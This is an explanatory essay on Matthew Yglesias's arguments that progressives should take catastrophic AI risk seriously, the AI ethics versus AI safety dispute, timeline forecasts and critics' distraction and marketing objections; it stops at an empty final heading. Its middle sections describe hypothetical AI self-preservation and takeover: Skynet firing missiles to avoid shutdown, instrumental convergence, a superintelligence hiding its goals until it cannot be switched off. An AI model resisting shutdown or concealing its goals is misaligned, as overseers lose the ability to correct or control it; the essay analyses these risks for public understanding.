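# Matthew Yglesias's case to progressives for taking catastrophic AI risk seriously

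## Yglesias and the dispute he joined

Matthew Yglesias is a centre-left American political journalist who argued in several essays in 2022 and 2023 that advanced artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe, and that the people trying to prevent one are not cranks. Much of the resistance to that view comes from further left, from scholars who study the harm that AI systems already do and writers who distrust the companies that build them. Many of these critics hold that talk of doom draws attention away from present harms, or that it makes the industry's products look more impressive than they are. Researchers had been arguing about this for several years before Yglesias took up the subject, but the dispute stayed mostly out of public view until the spring of 2023, by which time two of his three main essays had appeared.

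### A columnist whom officials read

Yglesias, born in 1981, studied philosophy at Harvard and began blogging about politics there in 2002. He later wrote for *The American Prospect*, *The Atlantic*, the blog of the Center for American Progress (a think tank close to the Democratic Party) and *Slate*. In 2014 he founded Vox, a news site that specialises in explaining policy, with Ezra Klein and Melissa Bell. He left in November 2020 to write a newsletter, Slow Boring, saying he wanted more freedom to challenge the outlook of young college graduates in the media. The name comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who described politics as the slow boring of hard boards. Slow Boring advertises "difficult, rigorous conversations that don't always flatter our biases".

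Most of Yglesias's work is about economic growth and the obstacles to it, so he is not naturally inclined to oppose new technology. He has campaigned for years to make it easier to build housing, and in his book *One Billion Americans* (2020) he proposed more immigration and more public spending on child care so that the United States could roughly triple its population. In *Through a Glass, Smugly*, the left-wing writer John Ganz (2026) summarised Yglesias's more recent programme as smaller deficits, higher taxes on the wealthy, deregulation, freer trade and immigration policies that enlarge the workforce.

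His readership matters more here than its size suggests. In 2021 his Twitter account was among the most popular with a sample of 150 Biden administration staff who had public accounts. Peter Shamshiri (2026), in *The Incoherence of Matt Yglesias*, wrote that the newsletter "reportedly has an audience at senior levels of the Democratic Party". By December 2024 the idea of his influence was familiar enough for Yglesias (2024) to joke about it in the headline of *Have I been running the Biden Administration?*, which set out his disagreements with the administration's approach.

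It is less clear whether progressives value his opinion. Shamshiri calls him a centrist and objects above all to "popularism", the advice that Democrats should stress their popular positions and play down the divisive ones. Ganz objects more to how Yglesias thinks and argues than to any single proposal. Neither objection concerns AI, but a reader who shares them will not accept a new cause just because Yglesias recommends it.

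### His link to effective altruism

Critics of AI safety often treat effective altruism as a party to the dispute. The movement tries to find and fund the most cost-effective ways of doing good, and many of its members hold some form of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority because so many people may live in it. Yglesias has open ties to the movement. In August 2022 he wrote in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that 10 percent of subscription revenue from his newsletter, Slow Boring, went to GiveWell's Maximum Impact Fund. GiveWell looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. The newsletter still advertises a 10 percent donation, now to GiveWell's Top Charities Fund. In January 2023 he interviewed GiveWell's co-founder in *A conversation with GiveWell's Elie Hassenfeld* (Yglesias 2023), and in December 2024 his readers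 gave more than $300,000 to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people.

GiveWell's recommendations are in global health and poverty, so none of this money pays for work on AI, and the donations give Yglesias no financial stake in anyone's views on it. The connection to AI is through people and institutions, as he described in a footnote to the August 2022 essay. Holden Karnofsky and Hassenfeld set out to help donors find cost-effective charities. Dustin Moskovitz, who had made a fortune at Facebook, funded them and then began to look at larger causes, including threats to humanity's survival. Yglesias wrote that this is how the researcher Ajeya Cotra came to be paid to forecast the progress of AI.

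When that essay appeared, Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, was giving heavily to the movement, and Yglesias mentioned his money without alarm. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed three months later, and in November 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud. After that, people who defended AI safety had to answer for its association with him.

### What the words mean

AI ethics is research and advocacy on harms that AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power. For example, some hiring software scores applicants lower because of their race, and they lose the job and may never learn why. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Olle Häggström (2024) adds deepfakes, copyright, privacy and AI's energy use to the field's concerns.

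AI safety is research and advocacy on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Its typical example is a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In this example, the AI has a goal that conflicts with human welfare and hides it until nobody can switch the system off. People in the field also speak of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's, unlike a program that only plays chess.

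Two further terms describe how bad the outcome could be. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of societies. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If an AI system started a war that killed a billion people, that would be catastrophic, but the survivors might recover. The disaster would be existential if the system killed everyone or left the survivors permanently under its control.

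Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. In *The case for Terminator analogies*, published on Slow Boring in April 2022, Yglesias described the problem as designing a superintelligent machine "without accidentally unleashing a catastrophe". He separated it from "other AI ethics issues like algorithmic bias or adverse labor market impacts". By writing "other", he treated alignment as a topic within AI ethics, which is not how most people in either field would have described it.

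The critics have two main objections. The distraction argument is that focusing on existential risk takes attention and resources from present harms. The marketing argument is that talk of doom serves AI companies by making their products seem powerful or by shaping regulation in their favour. A critic can hold either view without the other.

Hardly any of this vocabulary is neutral. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) found a problem with each of the common labels. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that a biased policing tool doesn't threaten the safety of the people it misidentifies. "Ethics" suggests that the other side has none, although longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy. "Misalignment" can be a euphemism for discrimination. Many writers have instead used "near-term" and "long-term" risks, but those terms are now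 the most outdated, because bias will be around for the foreseeable future and a growing number of researchers expect dangerous systems within years. Häggström wants to drop both terms for that reason.

### Two communities

In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had just begun a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, said in a talk that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", and compared them to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. Häggström, a mathematician who recounts the talk and says his own sympathies lie mostly with safety, thinks the comparison is exaggerated but closer to the truth than he would like.

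The two fields have different academic origins. According to Bristow and colleagues, AI ethics grew from research on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their technologies shape each other. AI safety has roots in mid-twentieth-century control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system on course, but most of its present members came together because of the prospect of existential risk. Many researchers in one field had never worked with anyone in the other.

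Their politics differ as well. Many AI ethicists start by asking how a new system will affect the most disadvantaged people in society. They see a biased algorithm as a symptom of existing prejudice and inequality. Safety researchers take an approach closer to utilitarianism. They seek to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and look for technical solutions to problems stated in the abstract. Ethicists have complained that the people who claim to speak for all humanity are mostly highly educated white men from affluent backgrounds, and that this limits what they notice.

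Differences in funding added to the resentment. Effective altruist donors, chiefly Moskovitz, paid for much of the early safety research, while AI ethics relied more on universities and on foundations with a social-justice programme. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, for example, helped fund the independent institute that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru opened in December 2021. Bristow and colleagues report a belief among ethicists that the safety camp was better organised, recruited more successfully among students and placed more of its sympathisers in influential posts. Some on the safety side dispute that this imbalance exists. The safety side had grievances too, chiefly that ethicists answered arguments about uncontrollable AI with insults.

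Bristow and colleagues present these portraits as stereotypes, and warn that once people sort themselves into two camps they stop listening to anyone whose opinions don't fit either one. In their view, both communities want stronger regulation of companies, doubt that those companies take responsibility seriously, and worry that design flaws will be harder to undo later. Other researchers had stressed the overlap as early as 2019. Häggström points out that it has become especially clear in research on large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, where the same model may be both discriminatory and deceptive.

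That criticism is fair as a description of individual researchers, but it does less to explain the public argument, in which people quickly took sides. By June 2023 David Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, counted at least three extremes: those who feared for civilisation; critics such as Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, who saw the fear as a diversion from surveillance and exploitation; and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible. Meyer noticed that Andreessen, like the industry's critics, called the existential worry unscientific and suspected that regulation would protect established companies from competitors.

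### From "Stochastic Parrots" to the executive order

In his third main essay, *The techno-optimist's fallacy*, published on Slow Boring, Yglesias replied to Andreessen. The table lists this essay and the two earlier ones alongside the events that made AI risk a public issue.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors publish the "Stochastic Parrots" paper |
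| Early April 2022 | Google announces PaLM, a language model; OpenAI announces DALL-E 2, an image generator |
| April 12, 2022 | Yglesias publishes *The case for Terminator analogies* |
| August 2022 | Yglesias publishes *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction |
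| October 16, 2023 | Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" |
| October 2023 | Yglesias publishes *The techno-optimist's fallacy* |
| October 30, 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |

The "Stochastic Parrots" paper gave AI ethics its best-known phrase, a term for language models that string words together by statistical pattern, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic Parrots" also warned that such models absorb bias from their training text and use a lot of energy. Before it was published, Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper. She said the company fired her, and Google said she had resigned. The episode helps explain why the later dispute was so bitter. Ethicists had seen companies punish people who raised present harms, and then heard some of the same companies speak earnestly about future ones.

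When Yglesias published his Terminator essay, PaLM and DALL-E 2 were about a week old and few people outside the industry had used a capable language model. His longtermism essay followed a surge of press coverage for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. The essay was in circulation by August 22, when a blogger who rejects many longtermist premises recommended it in *More Longtermism* (2022) as "interesting and pretty compelling". Both essays therefore predate ChatGPT and could not have been responses to the 2023 dispute.

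That quarrel began in earnest with the pause letter. Its signatories, who eventually numbered more than 30,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Ethicists objected that the letter favoured speculative risks over harms already under way. The shorter statement of May 2023 had more eminent signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. People who already suspected that such warnings were a sales pitch took those three signatures as evidence.

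On the day Andreessen's manifesto came out, Paige Hagy's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' says the myth of Frankenstein* (2023) reported that it opened with the words "We are being lied to". Yglesias replied within a week, since *Tech Utopians and AI Doomers are two sides of the same coin* (2023) was quoting him by October 23. That article complained that optimists and doomsayers were equally insular and obsessed with technology. Yglesias did not address AI ethicists or progressives by name in any of the three essays. In the last, he was arguing against Andreessen, a billionaire who dismissed both existential risk and algorithmic bias.

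Biden's order, issued two weeks after the manifesto, addressed concerns of both communities. It required the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and it directed federal agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as housing and criminal justice. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

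## Yglesias's argument that the danger is real

Yglesias never set out his whole case in one place. He explained in the Terminator essay how a machine could come to threaten everyone, and he explained in the longtermism essay why anyone who expected that soon would want to prevent it. In his reply to Andreessen, he addressed the belief that new technology always turns out well. He didn't try to prove in any of the three that dangerous AI is coming. He relied on researchers for that, and he was open about how little he could check.

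### What Skynet gets right

On Slow Boring in April 2022, Yglesias argued that the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, which happens off screen, is a fair introduction to AI risk. Skynet, a computer network that the American military builds to run its defences, starts the war to exterminate humanity. He thought the android that Arnold Schwarzenegger plays, which is what most people remember, has nothing to do with real AI risk.

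The war has a different cause in each of the first two films. In the first, Skynet's job is to eliminate threats, and it decides that all people are threats, including those it is supposed to defend. Its builders wanted a machine that could think faster and better than they do, so they can't follow its reasoning well enough to catch the mistake. In the second, Skynet learns so quickly that its operators panic and try to switch it off. It can't do its job if it is off, so it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home.

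The second version is closer to what safety researchers fear, because it doesn't depend on a badly worded order. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if the system keeps running, which gives it a reason to resist anyone who might stop it. Very different goals therefore lead to the same intermediate steps, which researchers call instrumental convergence. The argument requires only a system that can plan and foresee its own shutdown. The system need not be malicious or conscious, although Yglesias thought it mattered whether a machine that "becomes self-aware" was plausible. A film cannot show that real systems would behave this way, and Yglesias offered no experiment that did.

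Kelsey Piper, who covered AI risk for Vox, disliked the comparison when Yglesias raised it with her on the podcast *The Weeds* in March 2021. She said science fiction had damaged work on the problem, because people imagine robots that develop "a deep loathing for humanity" and dismiss the subject as ridiculous. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, skluug, replied to her in a post that prompted Yglesias's essay. In it, skluug pointed out that the films show no such loathing. Skynet acts to protect itself, which is the instrumental motive that researchers describe. The real worry and the fictional one rest on the same two premises, that people may build machines more powerful than themselves and that the machines may not share their goals.

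skluug also called it "fundamentally dishonest" to deny the resemblance for fear of sounding silly, though without accusing anyone of deliberate deception, and thought it bad tactics as well. A listener who hears that AI risk is nothing like *Terminator*, followed by a description of machines killing everyone, will suspect evasion. The post did concede some differences. The films' humans and machines fight on fairly even terms, whereas a superintelligence would probably win easily, so the real problem might be "worse than Terminator". And Skynet becomes dangerous almost at once, while some researchers expect a slower disaster in which people come to depend on many AI systems that then fail them. On the plot skluug was right and Piper was wrong. Whether the comparison persuades more people than it puts off is a separate question, and neither of them had tested it.

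AI researchers who thought the danger was imaginary disliked the films too. BBC News' *Why Terminator*, timed for the release of *Terminator: Dark Fate* in 2019, quoted several of them. Edward Grefenstette of Facebook called AGI unrealistic, since progress still consisted of very specific skills in controlled settings. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor, said that most so-called AI used a lot of computing power and data to find statistical correlations. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, said the best systems could not even control the body of a mouse. He worried more about people using AI for surveillance and war, and about its effect on inequality.

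Yglesias agreed that a program for playing Go would not declare war on anyone. He considered the point about bodies irrelevant, because Skynet does its damage with missiles and a computer can obviously fire a missile. He thought the real question was whether narrow programs would give way to general ones. On that question, he observed only that computers had improved very rapidly in the past and that AI seemed to be doing so now. A French program had just beaten eight world champions at bridge, and DALL-E 2 and PaLM had appeared the week before.

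This was thin evidence for superintelligence, but the sceptics' argument from narrowness has held up much worse. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), AI systems could by then do most tasks that take a person seconds, were progressing through those that take hours, and were close to doing those that take a full day. Bengio changed his mind, and in 2023 he signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction. Yglesias made a smaller mistake when he treated complacent researchers' irritation with the films as good evidence that worried researchers should embrace them. People also object to analogies because they are misleading.

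### Why a ban would not be enough

In the second Terminator film, Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying the research programme that leads to Skynet. In the third, we learn that she only delayed it. Yglesias liked this because it seemed true to how governments behave. The American, Russian and Chinese militaries are large, secretive and afraid of falling behind, so sabotaging one project would not persuade any of them to give up.

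Yglesias used two other writers' fiction to rule out easier remedies. Isaac Asimov's robots have built-in laws that forbid them to harm people, but Yglesias argued that competing armies will want machines that can kill. In William Gibson's novels, a special police force prevents anyone from creating AGI. Yglesias wrote that adopting such a rule in the United States alone would be "unilateral disarmament" and would hand the lead to China. He concluded that somebody has to solve the technical problem and build safe, powerful systems that could then prevent dangerous ones.

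Yglesias reached this conclusion too quickly. He gave good reasons to doubt a ban by one country, but he did not consider an agreement among rivals. Governments have limited nuclear weapons by treaty despite a similar fear of being overtaken. Advanced AI also depends on large numbers of specialised chips from a few very expensive factories, which inspectors could watch more easily than they could watch programmers. Such an agreement may still prove impossible, but until someone shows that it is, the need to build safe superintelligence remains an assumption. It is a risky assumption because every company and government in the race can use it as a reason to hurry.

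Yglesias was less sure that the public needed to hear any of this, and wrote that the value of mass communication was "not obvious to me". He wrote the essay partly to help a student who wanted to work on AI safety and had complained that his classmates had never heard of the field. If mass communication did matter, he suggested, people should make more popular films that touch on the problem. A hit adaptation of Asimov's *The Caves of Steel* would give journalists an occasion to explain why the robots' laws wouldn't work. skluug cited asteroid defence as a precedent, since it won political support at about the time *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* reached cinemas. Toby Ord, the philosopher who supplied the example, was not optimistic that this could be repeated for other risks.

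### A question of fact

By August 2022 Yglesias thought he had been explaining the issue badly. Because the people most concerned about AI called themselves longtermists, he had presented their concern as the product of unusual ideas about the far future. He corrected this in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, also on Slow Boring, explaining that the longtermists who work on AI say there is a significant chance that current research will cause human extinction within 20 to 40 years. He granted that this claim is very controversial, but argued that it becomes no more controversial when they add that people should try hard to prevent extinction.

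Yglesias compared catastrophic AI risk to a new malaria parasite discovered by someone working on a bed-net programme. In his example, the parasite's biology makes it very likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetime of people now living. The discoverer would need to convince others that the parasite was real, but would not need to convert them to the charitable outlook that had led to the bed nets. People who care mainly about their town, fish or the arts, or only about themselves and their families, would all have reason to act.

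The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) had made much the same case four months earlier in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He complained that effective altruists asked people to value descendants in the year 30,000 before mentioning that AI might kill everyone they knew. A later essay, *A case against strong longtermism*, cites both men for the view that strong longtermism has no real practical applications. Yglesias made a narrower claim, that one particular danger needs no special philosophy to matter if it is as large and as near as its believers think.

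Longtermism can still change what a person does about the danger. In a reply beneath Alexander's post, MacAskill argued that people who care only about the present generation may want to build aligned AI faster if they think the chance of disaster is small compared with the good it could do them. Someone who also counts all future generations would want a much lower chance of disaster. MacAskill also worried that recruits who joined only out of fear for their own lives would leave if progress slowed. Holden Karnofsky took a middle position in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good*, published on Cold Takes. He thought the risks were so large and neglected that they would deserve attention even on modest estimates of how many people they affect, but he was less sure he would think so if the risks were very small.

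Yglesias introduced longtermism with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A nuclear war that killed 99.9 percent of today's 8 billion people would leave about 8 million, who could rebuild and have an enormous number of descendants. A war that killed everyone would prevent all those later lives, so Parfit thought the difference between the two outcomes was much larger than most people believe.

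Yglesias then described a conclusion that he expected most readers to find odd. Suppose climate change has a 0.001 percent chance of causing extinction, and that killing half of humanity would cut the chance to 0.0001 percent. Killing 4 billion people to reduce the risk by nine in a million would save more lives than it took only if extinction would prevent more than about 440 trillion future lives. Yglesias's figure for the next 10,000 years was hundreds of billions. With 500 billion future lives at stake, the killing would save 4.5 million of them on average, far fewer than the 4 billion killed. It could appeal only to somebody who expects humanity to last far longer or settle the galaxy, and who gives those possible people full weight.

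Concern about AI doesn't require counting future people. A 1 percent chance that AI soon kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people already alive, roughly the toll of the Second World War. The argument depends on whether 1 percent is a reasonable estimate.

### The forecasts he relied on

Yglesias cited Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate of when companies would be able to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to set off an explosion in science and technology. He reported that her median date was around 2050, which she had since revised to 2040. That was her view in 2022, and forecasts have changed a good deal since.

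Using a method known as biological anchors, she estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, partly by analogy with the human brain, and compared that with how fast the computation available to AI companies was growing. Astral Codex Ten concluded in 2026 that she had been right about most of the hard parts, including the huge investment in data centres. Her big mistake was underestimating how quickly better algorithms would let developers achieve the same result with less computation. She had expected efficiency to improve by about 30 percent a year, relying mainly on one paper about image recognition, but the real figure was about 200 percent.

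This error and smaller ones in the same direction led her to assume that effective computing power grew 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes almost 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. A later version of the model, using the corrected figures, puts AGI at around 2030.

Other forecasters have moved in the same direction, though not steadily. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts how short timelines became popular in early 2025, lost support later that year, and returned in early 2026, when many experts began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* tracks the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his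 median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the project's next update gave a slightly earlier date again. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra wrote that predictions about software engineering she had made on January 14, 2026 already felt "much too conservative".

All this supports Yglesias's claim about timing, but it is much weaker evidence on whether powerful AI would turn on people. On that point, he slightly overstated Cotra's view. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra considered what would probably happen if companies trained one powerful model on many kinds of task using human feedback and took no special precautions. Yglesias mentioned the missing precautions, but a few lines later he wrote of "malevolent AIs" that would probably take over, and of a "high probability of human extinction".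 A takeover need not kill everyone, and his earlier essay had shown that AI could be dangerous without being malevolent. In January 2026, Cotra published a forecast on Planned Obsolescence that gave a 0.5 percent chance of humanity permanently losing control of AI that year. She took the possibility seriously, but a reader of Yglesias's summary might have expected a much higher figure.

### Lifland's objection

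Reducing a terrible risk may not be the best use of additional money. Eli Lifland, who now forecasts with Kokotajlo, raised this difficulty in August 2022 after testing the claim that existential risk should come first even for people who ignore future generations. Counting only present lives, he estimated that saving one would cost about $375 through AI safety and $4,500 through global health, and that animal welfare would achieve an equivalent benefit for $450. He considered the estimates so rough that he treated even these gaps as approximate ties. He concluded that ranking existential risk clearly above the alternatives may require caring about people not yet born.

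Yglesias answered on Slow Boring that the idea of prioritising is "a little bit fake". He wrote five columns a week and thought AI risk worth taking seriously, but repeating that every day would have bored his readers and helped nobody. He had told people closer to the work that he would write about AI policy if they had ideas for him, but they mostly had none. He had written more about preventing pandemics because he had specific measures to recommend. So he was doing nearly everything he could about AI, even though that was hardly anything.

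This describes a columnist's position well, and probably most people's. It is less useful to a foundation with a fixed budget or a student choosing a career, who cannot spend the same money or years on two causes. Lifland's objection still applies to them, but it does little to weaken Yglesias's main point, since a problem can deserve serious attention without ranking first.

### The reply to Andreessen

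In early 2023 Yglesias started several drafts of an article against what he called the techno-optimist's fallacy, but abandoned them because he doubted that anyone believed it. The fallacy starts from the truth that technological progress has on the whole done people enormous good, and concludes that each new technology must be good too. Then Andreessen declared in his manifesto that more technology can solve any material problem, and listed the Green Revolution, electric light, heating, air conditioning, vaccines and the internet as proof. Yglesias replied on Slow Boring that he had wasted an hour on the internet the previous night watching somebody make meatball subs, while the other five routinely save lives.

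His counterexamples were deliberately crude. Drug makers have become much more productive at manufacturing and distributing fentanyl, with terrible results. He also noted that nobody can buy a tactical nuclear weapon at Walmart, or thinks they should be able to. He largely agreed with the optimists about nuclear power, blaming 1970s activists for heavy regulations that made reactors uneconomic. But he added that somebody still has to store the waste properly, so some regulation is needed.

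These examples refute the general claim, but they don't show that AI is more like fentanyl than like vaccines. To make that case, Yglesias compared AI to aliens with advanced technology. If they were due to arrive tomorrow, people would rightly be both excited and frightened. Ships that could cross the ocean were very bad news for the indigenous peoples of the Americas. Unlike a drug, the aliens would have their own goals, which makes them more like the superintelligence that worries safety researchers.

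The comparison works only if AI companies are building something of the kind, and Yglesias said he was "not qualified" to judge whether they were. But he had seen systems learn to see, read and communicate over the previous five years, so he would not dismiss the companies' claims out of hand. He concluded that what the companies say they are making would plainly be risky if they succeeded. This is compatible with the suspicion behind the marketing argument, that the companies exaggerate.

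Yglesias attacked the view that every invention is good, but one subscriber objected in the comments that techno-optimists think only that activists and officials are bad at deciding which inventions to allow. This milder view is harder to answer, and Yglesias's own account of nuclear power supports it. The essay hardly mentions the left, except as the "Luddites and de-growthers and socialists" who had irritated the optimists into overreacting. A progressive who already distrusted Andreessen would have found little to disagree with, but no reply to the distraction argument.

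### From takeover to payroll taxes

Yglesias later grew tired of the contest between "doomers" and optimists, as he made clear in *What the AI debate is really about* (2024), and began to write more about work. *It's time to take AI job loss seriously*, published in March 2025, warned of big changes to which policy would have to adjust. He developed the point that May in Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, where he described three possible futures. AI progress might stall, it might bring a "short-term singularity or global doom scenario", or it might transform the economy in a more ordinary way, with large benefits and large costs. He devoted nearly all of the essay to the third.

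Yglesias disputed Vice President JD Vance's claim in an interview that technology mostly makes workers more productive without replacing them. Vance gave the example of bank tellers, whose jobs had survived the cash machine. Yglesias pointed out that the number of tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half, so the old predictions that machines would replace them may have been more early than wrong. Vance also suggested that truck drivers would get more sleep. Yglesias replied that self-driving trucks save money by doing without drivers, and that "lying to people won't help".

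His example of a problem that governments could avoid was the funding of pensions. If AI does more of the work, a country can more easily afford to support retirees. But American Social Security and Medicare draw on payroll taxes, so if wages shrink as a share of the economy, both programmes will run out of money sooner, even as the country grows richer. He proposed taxing pollution and congestion and reducing taxes on useful activity. He admitted that he had favoured these policies for ten or fifteen years and that they were not creative enough, and he had no proposal for preventing a takeover.

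Yglesias most wanted better political leadership. He argued that house fires are a minor issue today because people organised fire departments and wrote building codes, and that AI would need the same kind of work from politicians who understood both the technology and the tax system. He thought that by 2028 AI might overshadow many of the issues that dominated politics when he wrote. He gave Vance some credit for engaging with the subject, which he thought Donald Trump and most Democrats were not doing.

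## The critics' argument that doom talk distracts and sells

Most critics of doom talk were answering open letters, company executives and a few famous scientists, not Yglesias. Besides making the distraction and marketing arguments, some critics reject the philosophy behind the warnings, or doubt that a language model could ever do what the worriers fear. Refuting one of these objections does not refute the others, even though many critics hold them all.

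### The reply to the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute cited "Stochastic Parrots" in its pause letter of March 2023, among its evidence that AI was dangerous. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written the paper, objected within days in a statement published through Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. They wrote that the harms from "so-called AI" are "real and present" and result from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

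According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they still supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real media, which they had proposed themselves in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these ideas and steered the discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds".

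Much of the argument depends on the point about people and corporations. Suppose a city buys software to detect welfare fraud, and the software wrongly flags poor families. A law can hold both the seller and the city responsible. Warnings that AI might escape human control have no such culprit, and they let the companies building it appear to be worried bystanders. This form of the distraction argument assumes only that legislators and journalists have limited time, and that powerful people would rather discuss a vague future threat than a specific present one. Someone can accept it without believing that extinction is impossible.

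Mitchell, who used to oversee ethical AI research at Google, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". She also thought it unclear what would count as more powerful than GPT-4, which would make a pause harder to enforce.

That August, Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, made the case in the *Scientific American* article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). They wanted policy to be based on solid research, including social science, into harms such as heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families.

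### Whose danger counts

Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation objected to the word "existential" in an interview with *Slate*, excerpted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. Low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe are already at risk, she said, and AI systems now threaten or shape their existence. She argued that if a danger becomes existential only when it also reaches the most privileged person in the world, the threats to everyone else "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person".

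Whittaker was speaking about Geoffrey Hinton in particular when she talked to Fast Company in May 2023. Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, had just left Google so that he could talk freely about AI's dangers. Fortune (2023) reported that he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that humanity's survival is threatened when "smart things can outsmart us". Whittaker called this an "autumn-years redemption tour" and said Hinton "didn't really show up" when Gebru and Mitchell were risking their careers at Google.

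Hinton had also said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. In a passage quoted by Hasnain, in *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker found it stunning that anyone would say this about harms that fall most heavily on people society has long marginalised. Hinton said elsewhere that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention, but that being replaced as the most intelligent beings on Earth was a more serious threat to humanity.

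Whittaker was objecting to different standards of proof. A speculative danger to everyone can win the attention of governments, while people with a documented grievance have to keep proving it. Pointing out that extinction would kill marginalised people too does not answer that objection. Yglesias thought it an advantage that someone who cared only about their own family would still have a reason to worry about AI. Whittaker thought that if a danger has to threaten comfortable people before they act, their priorities are wrong. Her criticism of how societies choose their emergencies is fair, but it is no reason to think the risk of extinction is small.

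### Fear as a sales pitch

Bender had already criticised the pause letter on social media. She was glad that its signatories asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and untruth, but she called their other questions "unhinged" hype that helped AI's builders sell it. A warning that a product may overpower humanity may mainly convince investors that the product is powerful. The novelist Stephen Marche similarly argued in the *Guardian* that doom talk is a form of advertising. Brian Merchant, then a technology columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, had made the same argument about OpenAI in April 2023.

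Freethought Blogs' *Existential alarms about AI and longtermism* (2023) cited Merchant's column and collected hostile reactions to the one-sentence statement on extinction. In one, the technology writer Robert Bateman pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a signatory, had talked a few weeks earlier about leaving the European market over proposed rules on disclosing training data. Bateman's point is better evidence than a guess about motives, because it compares what Altman said about a distant danger with how he responded to a rule that would soon apply to him.

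Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gave a careful version of the marketing argument the same week. Mowshowitz (2023), a blogger who is himself very worried about extinction, reproduced Calo's posts and some of the replies in his weekly round-up, *AI #14*. Calo saw two reasons for AI developers to raise the alarm. First, dealing with AI's effects on labour, privacy or the environment would cost them money, while protecting the world against a machine "waking up" would not. Second, the alarm persuades people that AI is as momentous as splitting the atom, though he thought the systems only use human training data to guess words, pixels or sounds. He accepted that many of those issuing the warning were sincere.

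Nate Silver, the election forecaster, mocked such theories, saying they "sound wise two glasses of chardonnay into a dinner party". Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, joked about a scheme to raise money by announcing that one's company might cause human extinction. Neither joke rebuts Calo's argument, which doesn't depend on a scheme, because people can sincerely believe a warning that is also good for business. Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risk at Cambridge, had a better answer. He counted more than 250 university professors among the signatories, with no products to promote. That makes marketing a poor explanation for the statement as a whole, though it may still explain why three chief executives signed.

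The cost to AI companies of guarding against extinction depends on what governments demand. Calo implied that it would be almost nothing, which Mowshowitz would have welcomed if it were true. The one-sentence statement contained no specific demands, so signing it required little of companies, but a six-month halt to training would have been expensive for any leading company.

Bender was still making the case three years later. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), a summary of a BBC article from that May, quotes her describing the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She also said the companies were distracting people by telling everyone to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and exploited labour.

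### The beliefs behind the race

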